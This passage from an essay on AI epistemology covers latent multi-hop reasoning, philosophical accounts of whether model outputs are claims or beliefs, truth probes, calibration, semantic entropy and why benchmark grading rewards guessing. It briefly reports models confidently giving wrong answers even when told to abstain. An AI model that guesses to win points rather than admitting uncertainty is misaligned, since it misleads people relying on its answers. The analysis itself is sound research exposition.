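*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports similar evidence from another model, Gemma-2-27B. The prompts paired a city with the capital of its country, such as Lausanne with Bern, without naming the country. The model showed signs of first representing the country and then using it to find the capital.

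Answering such questions correctly doesn't prove that a model combines facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" only because her name often occurs near those words. The researchers therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that performance fell to nearly a third when direct shortcuts were removed.

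Knowing both facts does not guarantee that a model combines them. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that models often retrieve the intermediate item, the equivalent of Texas, but don't use it in later layers. A researcher who finds "Texas" in the activations still needs an intervention like the California swap to show that it affects the answer.

### Inference during training

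So far, inferring has meant combining facts when the model answers. Training can also produce a conclusion that no training document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without any of the distances in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning.

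The same research tested two simpler cases on frontier models of the time. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. Models trained only on pairs of numbers, x and f(x), could define the function f and calculate its inverse.

Models don't always connect what they learn in this way. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that they couldn't have seen the combined answer before. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could combine an invented fact with an ordinary one.

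*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) suggests that a model can fail to combine two facts because it learned them using unrelated internal features, so the intermediate item in one isn't connected to the same item in the other. In artificial settings, adding training examples that map each intermediate item to itself enabled models to combine the facts. Ordinary pretraining may partly provide this connection, because models learn to copy and restate text.

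This may also explain why the Paris experiment could succeed. Every distance depended on where the city was, so representing the unnamed city as Paris would have helped the model predict all of them. But a model can correctly predict two separate facts in its training data without linking them.

The Paris case doesn't fit neatly into the table of three routes. No document named the city, so the model can't have memorized a statement that it was Paris. But the model may not have inferred this when it answered. Training may already have linked the unnamed city to Paris, in which case the model was recalling a conclusion, much as a person remembers something they worked out last year. The person, though, once drew the conclusion consciously. Training adjusts the weights to improve predictions, perhaps without any step from premises to a conclusion, so it may count as inference only in the broader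 sense and not in Block's.

The Dallas question raises the same problem. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether models break such a question into steps or store the combined relation. Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku's training data never stated outright that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could still have learned to link Dallas directly to "Austin" because the two names often occur in the same texts. Searching the training data for the full statement can therefore rule out that the model copied it, but can't show that the model derives the answer each time someone asks.

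Researchers can get better evidence by changing one of the premises. Suppose they edit the weights so that the model gives Houston as the capital of Texas. The answer about Dallas should then also change to "Houston" if the model derives it when asked, but stay "Austin" if the model stored it separately. *Opening the Black Box* describes research in which such edits failed to carry over to questions that depended on the changed fact, often because "shortcut neurons" linked the first item directly to the last. In the Paris case, researchers could edit a few of the stored distances so that they pointed to a different city. If the model gave the new distances but still answered "Paris", it would probably be relying on a stored conclusion.

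Both tests require access to the model's weights. Someone using a commercial model can instead change the documents and ask for each component fact separately. If the model can't name the state Dallas is in but still answers "Austin", it probably isn't deriving the answer from that fact. If it gets both facts right, it could have either inferred the answer or remembered it.

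## Does a model's sentence express a belief or a claim?

Suppose the radiologist swaps the films and finds that the X-ray assistant's statement "There is an opacity in the left lower lung" depends on what the film shows. A thermometer's reading also depends on the temperature, but nobody thinks a thermometer claims or believes that the room is warm. In his essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars asked what an observation report requires beyond this dependence, and philosophers now apply his answer to language models.

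### The parrot that says "That's red"

In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, the philosopher Robert Brandom reads Sellars as holding that an observer needs two abilities. The first is a reliable disposition to respond differently to different stimuli, which even iron has, since it rusts in some surroundings and not in others. The second is the ability to make a move in what Sellars calls the "game of giving and asking for reasons".

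Suppose someone trains a parrot to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and it does so as accurately as a person. The parrot is disposed to say the sentence at the right times, but it can't use the sentence to make a claim. It doesn't treat "That's red" as a reason to call the thing coloured or to deny that it is green, and it doesn't treat "That's scarlet" as a reason to call it red. Brandom concludes that the noise means nothing to the parrot, although people can draw conclusions from it, as they do from a gauge.

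A person who says "That's red" endorses a claim and commits herself to its consequences, and other people may ask for her reasons. If a two-year-old says "The house is on fire," adults don't usually take him to have claimed anything. If a five-year-old says it, they ask her how she knows and what she thinks they should do. Brandom thinks words become claims when other people start to hold the speaker responsible for them, rather than at a fixed level of skill. Similarly, a society decides how old someone must be for a signature to commit them to a mortgage.

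On this account, an observer doesn't have to infer what she reports. A trained physicist can look into a cloud chamber and directly report a mu meson, a subatomic particle. If someone challenges her, she can point to the hooked vapour trail, but this doesn't mean she originally inferred the particle from it. An experienced radiologist may report an opacity in the same way. Inference still matters to what a report means, because the physicist's report counts as a report of a particle, rather than a trail, only if she knows what follows from there being a particle.

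Sellars also used the account to attack what he called the "Myth of the Given", the idea that a sensation can be evidence before the person brings it under any concept. In his view, something can justify a belief only if it can serve as a premise, so it must support some claims and conflict with others. A bare sensation of red does neither, so it can cause someone to believe that an apple is red but can't be their reason for believing it. Block thinks that perception needs no concepts, so he would have to explain in some other way how it supports beliefs. On Sellars's view, the X-ray assistant's grid of brightness values would justify nothing until something classified part of it as, for example, an opacity.

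### The tie shop

Sellars's story about a tie seller called John explains what people do when they say how something looks:

1. John learns to call ties "green" or "blue" when he sees them in daylight, and he is usually right.
2. The shop installs electric lights. Ties that he calls green inside often turn out to be blue when he and others examine them outside.
3. John becomes cautious. Under the lights he says that he is inclined to call a tie green, and would do so if he didn't know that he makes mistakes in this light.
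4. He learns to say "It looks green" instead of this long explanation.

Someone who says "It looks green" expresses the same response as someone who says "It is green", but doesn't endorse it. Descartes thought that statements about how things look report inner appearances that people know with certainty, and that this certainty could be a foundation for other knowledge. Sellars replies that John can't be wrong about how the tie looks because he hasn't claimed anything. People have to be able to claim that something is green before they can withhold that claim, so "looks green" can't come before "is green".

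A speaker can also endorse only part of a claim. Someone who says "The apple over there looks red" endorses the claim that there is an apple but not that it is red, whereas someone who says "It looks as though there were a red apple over there" endorses neither. The wording of an X-ray report can make similar distinctions. Someone who writes "The opacity in the left lower lung looks like pneumonia" endorses the opacity but not the diagnosis, and someone who writes "It looks as though there were an opacity in the left lower lung" endorses neither.

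Radiologists often write "appears", so a model can learn to produce such words without withholding anything. To use "it looks" as John does, the assistant would have to report opacities reliably, without the qualification, under normal conditions. It would also need information that something, such as a faulty detector, makes its response to the present film unreliable. Finally, there would have to be another way to settle the matter, perhaps a CT scan, just as John can take the tie outside.

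Most importantly, withholding the claim would have to affect what the assistant does next. A hospital could test this by telling the assistant that the detector was faulty. If the assistant changes "there is an opacity" to "there appears to be an opacity" but still recommends antibiotics because of the opacity, it has changed only its wording.

### Can a model own a claim?

Sellars's parrot is a poor match for language models, although people often compare them to parrots. The parrot responds to red things but can't infer anything from "red". A language model can easily infer "coloured" from "red" and reject "green", but a model trained only on text doesn't respond to red things. Brandom's account requires both responding and inferring, so a vision-language model comes closer to meeting it.

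In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton argues that language models already take part in linguistic practice. When a model outputs "The capital of France is Paris", the sentence supports the conclusion that Paris is in France and rules out Lyon as the capital, and the model can adjust its output when a user corrects it. Leighton thinks models are sensitive to norms in this way but do not own them. Owning them would mean treating one's claims as commitments that one has to answer for. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) likewise find that Brandom's theory, which explains a sentence's meaning by its role in inference, fits how these models work.

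Sambrotta (2026), in a commentary on *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, thinks this concedes too much. He argues that a model's outputs conform to patterns of good inference because training made those word sequences probable, and that conforming to a pattern, as planets do to Kepler's laws, isn't the same as following a norm. He therefore calls the outputs simulations of assertion. He also doesn't think the model usually asserts things on someone else's behalf, as a spokesperson does, because in most conversations no identifiable person stands behind its outputs.

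Sambrotta's contrast between statistical training and the way children learn is weaker than it looks. On Brandom's account, children also begin with trained responses, including responses to words with other words. These responses become claims when other people recognise the child as competent and hold her responsible. So statistical training doesn't by itself rule out commitments. It is harder to say what it would mean to hold a model to what it said.

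In an essay in a York University journal, Muhammad describes testing this on a Claude Sonnet model. He pushed the model's explanation towards morally loaded terms, then stipulated a finding that contradicted one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its position, but it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing anything. This was one small test, so it can't show how models behave in general.

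A more general obstacle is that a standard language model starts every conversation in the same state. If one doctor persuades it to withdraw a claim, the next doctor may receive the same claim again. Giving the system a lasting memory or retraining the model could prevent this. Until then, the person or institution that issued the report has to withdraw it.

### Is generating text a way of judging?

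Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc argued in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) that language models form no judgements. They divide human judgement into seven stages and compare each with a step in a language model. For example, they compare how a person makes sense of a situation with how the model splits text into tokens. They also argue that the model has to produce an output, whereas a person can monitor their uncertainty and decide not to judge.

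One account describes text generation as a random walk from word to word, in which true and false continuations differ only in probability. On this view, the model therefore has no internal place where it could test, defend or retract a claim. The resulting condition, termed "Epistemia", is one in which plausible wording replaces evaluating a claim. On the same view, this happens even when the answer is correct, because the reader receives a finished answer that no one has judged.

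Some of the contrasts that Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw are too strong. A model's output probabilities don't show how it arrives at them, and the California swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku is evidence of an intermediate step about the state. Although a model must produce an output, it doesn't have to answer the question, and some models output "I can't see an image" instead. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would say that these are only words and that the model doesn't monitor its own uncertainty. But *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research from 2022 in which language models could often estimate how likely their answers were to be correct.

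In *Beyond Epistemia*, a reply published in July 2026, Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning and agree that the model doesn't judge, but they think the stage-by-stage comparison wrongly assumes that each stage of human judgement has a counterpart in the model. They compare this to treating the movement of a pen as a counterpart of interpreting the legal argument that someone writes with it. The movement may be necessary, but it isn't a poor attempt at interpretation, and splitting text into tokens likewise isn't a poor form of perception.

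Cabitza and Colombo also object that the comparison includes a person's body, history, colleagues and institutions but leaves out the model's users, its tools and the organisation that runs it. Individual people often confuse correlation with causation or are overconfident, and they do better when written records, replication and review expose their errors. Cabitza and Colombo therefore want to evaluate the whole practice in which people use the model.

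Their example is a clinician who consults a language model. She may use it alone, or through a system that keeps the model's own summary separate from passages quoted from an accredited guideline, shows where sources conflict, and makes her check and countersign each statement before it enters the record. The model could be the same in both cases, but the second arrangement lets people trace and challenge a claim. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard such additions as partial remedies that can make matters worse by making the outputs more persuasive.

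The reply is a convincing criticism of the seven-stage diagram, but it does not undermine the main claim, since both sides agree that producing the text is not judging. It also makes the value of the arrangement depend on somebody judging later, and a clinician who countersigns every statement unread has not done so.

### What would count as a belief?

People believe many things they never assert, so a model might have beliefs even if it makes no claims. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply to the argument that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. They say people who argue this confuse what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they still came to track the truth about many things. A model might similarly track whether statements are true because this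 helps it predict text.

Economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets, but a model gains nothing from winning one. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for a representation of truth inside the model. They set out four conditions that a representation can meet to varying degrees.

| Condition | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly correct on subjects where the model should have true beliefs | It marks "Penguins can fly" as true |
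| Coherence | It treats related statements consistently and covers logical combinations of them | It marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "The dog is to the left of the cup" as false |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects | The method works for cities but not for numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it to determine its output | Changing it has no effect on what the model outputs |

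They require accuracy instead of reasonableness because accuracy is easier to test and better explains why a model succeeds. The test questions must have settled answers, just as someone interpreting an unknown language would begin by asking its speakers about uncontested matters rather than monetary policy.

Use matters because a model could contain information about what is true without that information affecting what the model does. In one illustration, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. If a researcher changes the model's representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

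### How a truth probe works

To look for such a representation, researchers use a probe, a small separate model that receives only the language model's internal activations and never the statement itself. A linear probe looks for a single direction in these numbers that separates true statements from false ones:

1. Give the language model many statements whose truth is settled, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".
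2. Record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token of each statement. Call this list of numbers h.
3. Find weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones.
4. Test the probe on new statements, including negated ones and ones about other subjects.
5. Move the activations along the direction w and check whether the language model's answers change.

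A simple way to find the direction is to subtract the average activations for false statements from those for true ones. Real models have thousands of activations per statement, but suppose there were only two, with averages of (3, 2) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first activation matters, and the probe would classify a statement as true if that activation were above 2.

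A probe can score well without detecting truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements that contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A probe that responded only to whether Paris and "capital of France" belong together would fail in this way, because it would mark both the sentence and its negation as true. Even with negations in the training data, a probe could still be detecting what most people believe, or what is easy to verify online, since both usually match the truth on statements with settled answers.

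### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several newer results support the search for beliefs. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalised well, although it questions whether every language model has a truth direction. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, counts a model's answer as its belief only if the model answers related questions consistently. Larger models passed these checks more often. This is evidence that models' outputs are coherent, which several different internal mechanisms could explain.

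*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that a single truth direction is enough. Information about factual truth appears in early layers, but it separates from other features, such as whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, only in the middle layers. Information about whether arithmetic statements are true continues to emerge through the late layers. Telling the model to assess whether a statement is correct also changes the direction the probe finds. A probe's ability to generalise could fall to chance when a statement required counting over a list of more than two items, even familiar ones.

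These results are evidence against a simple form of uniformity, in which one probe at one layer works for everything. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for a more complicated form, in which the place to look varies but a method can predict it for each statement. For example, a model might evaluate "A and B" by first evaluating A and B separately, then combining the results in a later layer. No method for predicting where to look is yet known to work reliably for every subject.

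The evidence on coherence is also mixed. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence and proposes studying how far models depart from it. It treats a probe's probabilities as estimates of how strongly the model's internal state supports a statement, rather than as direct readings of its confidence. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* cites a 2025 result by Freedman and Toni that the confidence levels reported by models violate basic axioms of probability. For example, someone who is 70% confident that it will rain should be 30% confident that it won't. People violate these axioms too, so violations don't rule out belief unless they are severe.

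Use may be the hardest condition to establish. Researchers often change the activations and ask the model whether a statement is true, but this shows only that the representation affects answers to that kind of question. A belief should also guide other decisions, as in the umbrella example. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) therefore starts from behaviour and examines whether attributing beliefs to a model helps an observer predict what it will do in new circumstances. The settings include Werewolf, a game in which some players hide their roles, and screening for chronic kidney disease.

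We can reasonably conclude that some models distinguish true from false statements about simple, well-known facts, and that this distinction partly generalises, but it would be premature to call it a general system of beliefs. A probe for facts about capitals also doesn't show whether the X-ray assistant believes that a particular patient has an opacity. To test that, researchers would need films with reliable labels and evidence that the representation affects the assistant's recommendations as well as its description of the film.

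### Do the outputs mean anything?

A sentence can express a belief only if it means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's sentences have no meaning. They think that what words mean on a particular occasion depends partly on the speaker's intentions, and that language models have no intentions of the right kind.

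In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes the animal is there. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant. If a model outputs the same sentence, no intention determines whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to unambiguous words, because any string of letters could have a different meaning in another possible language. A speaker doesn't need to think about this, but her concepts must connect her words to the conventions of a particular language.

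They argue partly that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever meaning is relevant. This is true when the model first converts the word into numbers. But in later layers the numbers also depend on the preceding words, so "bat" can have a different representation after a passage about caves than after one about cricket. This weakens one of their reasons for denying that a model could have an intention, though the difference doesn't itself amount to one.

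The strongest reply comes from semantic externalism, the view that what a speaker's words refer to depends partly on facts outside her mind. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Lucy, who first learns of the mathematician Peano by reading on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. She can refer to Peano because she got the name from people who use it for him. A model's training text also consists of words with a history of meaningful use, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's words can inherit their reference from that history.

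Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed the name's reference. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any such intention must be very slight, and they see no clear argument that a model couldn't have it.

In an X-ray report, "left" by convention means the patient's left, which normally appears on the right of the image. An externalist can say that the assistant's "left" follows this convention, so the assistant has made an error if the opacity is on the patient's right. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the radiologist attributes this meaning to the output by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it. On either view, she would reject the report because it names the wrong side, so she can check it without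 settling the dispute. Settling what the words refer to would not make the report reliable either, because a model can refer successfully and still produce something false, as Poibeau points out in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*.

### Knowledge without belief

On the standard analysis, knowing something requires believing it, so if the X-ray assistant has no beliefs, it can't know that the patient has pneumonia. Reliabilism doesn't require an exchange of reasons, but it faces the same problem because it is a theory of which beliefs are justified. Someone who agrees with Radford that Albert knows the answers to the history quiz without believing them could deny that knowledge requires belief. They would then have to explain why the assistant is more like Albert than like a history book.

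If the assistant has beliefs but can't take on commitments, it would lack the kind of knowledge Sellars described, which requires a person to be able to give reasons for a claim and answer objections. It might still have the kind that some philosophers attribute to the chick sorters.

Even a system with no beliefs can help someone else to know something. Cabitza and Colombo point out that astronomers depend on telescopes for their knowledge, although a telescope doesn't perceive as an observer does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that people can gain knowledge by interpreting a model's outputs, but they don't count this as testimony, because on their view the model has told them nothing. So if an assistant writes "It is known that the patient has pneumonia", the sentence could be true because the radiologist knows it, even if the assistant knows nothing.

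## Does well-calibrated confidence justify a claim?

Suppose the X-ray assistant writes that the patient has a 70% chance of pneumonia, instead of writing "probably". That number may be right on average and still give the radiologist no information about this patient. It may also depend on something other than the film.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite a strict version that A. P. Dawid proposed for weather forecasters in 1982. Under this version, it must rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same must hold for every other percentage.

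Testers usually summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 100 diagnoses.

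| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 10 points | 4 points |
| 80% | 40 | 32 (80%) | 0 points | 0 points |
| 95% | 20 | 17 (85%) | 10 points | 2 points |

The ECE is 6 points, but it depends on how the tester groups the diagnoses, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a group. If the tester put all 100 diagnoses in one group, the average confidence would be 75%, the share correct would be 77%, and the ECE would be 2 points.

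### The same 70% for every patient

Suppose 70 of 100 patients have pneumonia. A system that outputs "70%" for every film is perfectly calibrated, but it lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher numbers to the ill than to the healthy. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher number than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

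| System | Output | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for everyone | 0 points | 0.5 |
| B | 60% for every ill patient, 50% for every healthy one | 43 points | 1 |
| C | 90% for 60 patients (54 of them ill), 40% for the other 40 (16 ill) | 0 points | 0.79 |

System B is badly calibrated, yet a doctor who knew how to read its numbers could sort the patients without a mistake. Calibration can also be easy to achieve. Kalai and colleagues point out that a language model could meet their calibration condition by giving every possible text the same probability, which requires no knowledge of the language.

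System C does well on both measures, but its confidence may not be based on the film. Suppose it outputs 90% for every patient in intensive care and 40% for everyone else. Its outputs would stay the same if the radiologist swapped the films. The ward is some evidence of pneumonia, so it can support "probably", but it doesn't support "There is an opacity in the left lower lung". The radiologist is like someone who has drawn a ball from Dretske's bag of mostly red balls without looking at it.

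Calibration also depends on the population in which a system is used. In a hospital where only 20% of patients have pneumonia, system A's 70% would be 50 points too high, even though the system had not changed.

### Where the number comes from

Engineers can calculate a confidence level from the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the model had a 72% chance of producing it. Longer answers get lower probabilities because they have more tokens, so researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities together. The result still measures how likely the wording is, so a model that always gives the same answer may seem uncertain because it divides its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

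Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each answer is a single letter. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions after pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues explain that the pretraining objective penalises a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low, whereas later training may reward other things.

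A user without access to the token probabilities can ask the model for a percentage. The model then generates "70%" the same way it generates the diagnosis, so the figure needs its own calibration test. In a related method, P(True), the tester gives the model its own answer, asks whether that answer is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence level.

Testers can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This works with commercial models that return only text, but the tester has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

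### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved that problem by grouping answers by meaning. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, in the sense that a different random draw would have produced a different answer. Their method has four steps:

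1. Sample ten answers to the same question, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model, GPT-3.5, judged this.
3. Estimate the probability p of each group by adding up the probabilities of its answers. If these are unavailable, use the group's share of the ten answers.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p, over the groups. It is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings.

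One of their questions was about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Suppose six of ten answers mean G12C and four mean G12D. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. If all ten answers were worded differently, the entropy over exact wordings would be ln 10, or about 2.30, even if they all meant the same thing.

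The researchers tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, and withheld the background passages so that the models would make more mistakes. Semantic entropy separated correct from incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. P(True), entropy over wordings and a classifier trained on the models' internal states all scored between 0.69 and 0.70. These models are now old. Semantic entropy can also discriminate well without being calibrated, because it is not a probability of being correct.

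The grouping step can raise false alarms. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. A high score also doesn't show why the answers vary. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that the cause could be a gap in what the model learned or a failure to pass information along within the model.

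### When every sample contains the same mistake

If all ten answers had been G12D, the semantic entropy would have been zero, just as if all ten had been correct. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cover consistent errors like this, which can come from misconceptions in the training data.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Asking the same question repeatedly therefore misses a greater share of the errors in larger models.

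They also compared detection methods on four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model), using trivia and science questions. The table gives the range of AUROC scores.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
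| Probe of the model's internal state, trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same probe combined with one of a second model | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

The result in the first row follows largely from the definition, since the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. The next three rows are more informative, because those methods don't compare samples and still did worse. Self-consistent errors apparently resemble correct answers inside the model as well as in its output.

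A second model helped because models tend to make different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. When Tan and colleagues used Qwen2.5 72B to check the 7B model's science answers, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's own internal state. Repeated samples from one model can show that it is guessing, but their agreement adds little if the model has learned something false.

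*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". Such a gate could catch a diagnosis that changes from one run to the next. But if the X-ray assistant mistakes the same skin fold for an opacity every time, the report will still pass.

### Why a calibrated model generates falsehoods

One might expect a perfectly calibrated language model to avoid false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that, after pretraining, the opposite is true. They relate generating text to the apparently easier task of classifying texts as valid or erroneous. In their test, half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier: it accepts a text if it gives the text a probability above 1 ÷ E, where E is the number of possible errors. With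 V as the number of valid texts, they prove that

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × classification error rate − V ÷ E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own texts exceed the threshold and how often training texts do.

When the classifier accepts an error, the model has given that error a probability above the threshold and will sometimes generate it. When the classifier rejects valid texts, the model has given them too little probability. A calibrated model still gives texts below the threshold as much total probability as the training distribution does. Very little of that probability goes to the valid texts among them, so the rest goes to errors. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and the last two terms are negligible, at least 20% of the generated texts contain errors.

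Classification must fail for birthdays, because no pattern connects a person with a date and each person has 364 wrong dates. The researchers use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often a new question will concern a fact missing from the training data, based on the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once. If 20% of the birthday examples give a birthday that occurs only once, a pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts small corrections, which bring it to about 18% with 100 million examples and perfect calibration.

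A model that never errs must therefore be miscalibrated in this sense. Such a model is easy to build, for example with a database of answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. The theorem also concerns the probabilities of whole texts at a single threshold, so it doesn't imply that an assistant that gives well-calibrated percentages must make false claims.

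The mathematics does not define truth either. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it generated a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper separates valid texts from errors, but assumes that the training data contain no errors. The researchers expect higher error rates with real data, which do contain errors.

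### When is it worth answering?

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

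They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. (The paper lists it as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct can then expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3 points.

The expected score is above zero only if p is above 0.75. At 60% confidence it is −0.6, so the model should abstain, and at 90% it is +0.6.

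Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose a cautious model answers 50 of 100 questions, gets 48 right and abstains on the rest. A second model gives the same 50 answers and guesses on the other 50, getting 10 of those right. Ordinary grading gives the cautious model 48 points and the second model 58. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the cautious model scores 48 − 2 × 3 = 42 and the second model scores 58 − 42 × 3 = −68.

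Some human examinations have long used such penalties. The new parts of the proposal are stating the threshold in each question and adding the rule to existing benchmarks, since developers already compete on those. A tester could then check whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, which doesn't require the model to state a percentage.

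The 2025 paper makes an argument about incentives but doesn't test whether models become more reliable when developers change the grading. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), again attributes unwarranted guessing to next-word prediction and accuracy-based tests. The diagnosis is plausible, but the remedy requires a model's confidence to be generally higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A system that is 70% confident about every film would abstain on all of them at a threshold of 75% and answer all of them at 50%. A model that is 95% confident in a consistent error would give the wrong answer at either threshold.

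An instruction to abstain may also have little effect on a model that was not trained to follow it. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Measuring semantic entropy would have detected the uncertainty, so the information was available, but the model did not use it to abstain.

### Features for familiar names

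Some models contain a signal that influences whether they abstain. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it in the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

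The researchers then split the models' activations into features and found some that were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown entities in all four categories. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma, the "known" feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" feature for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

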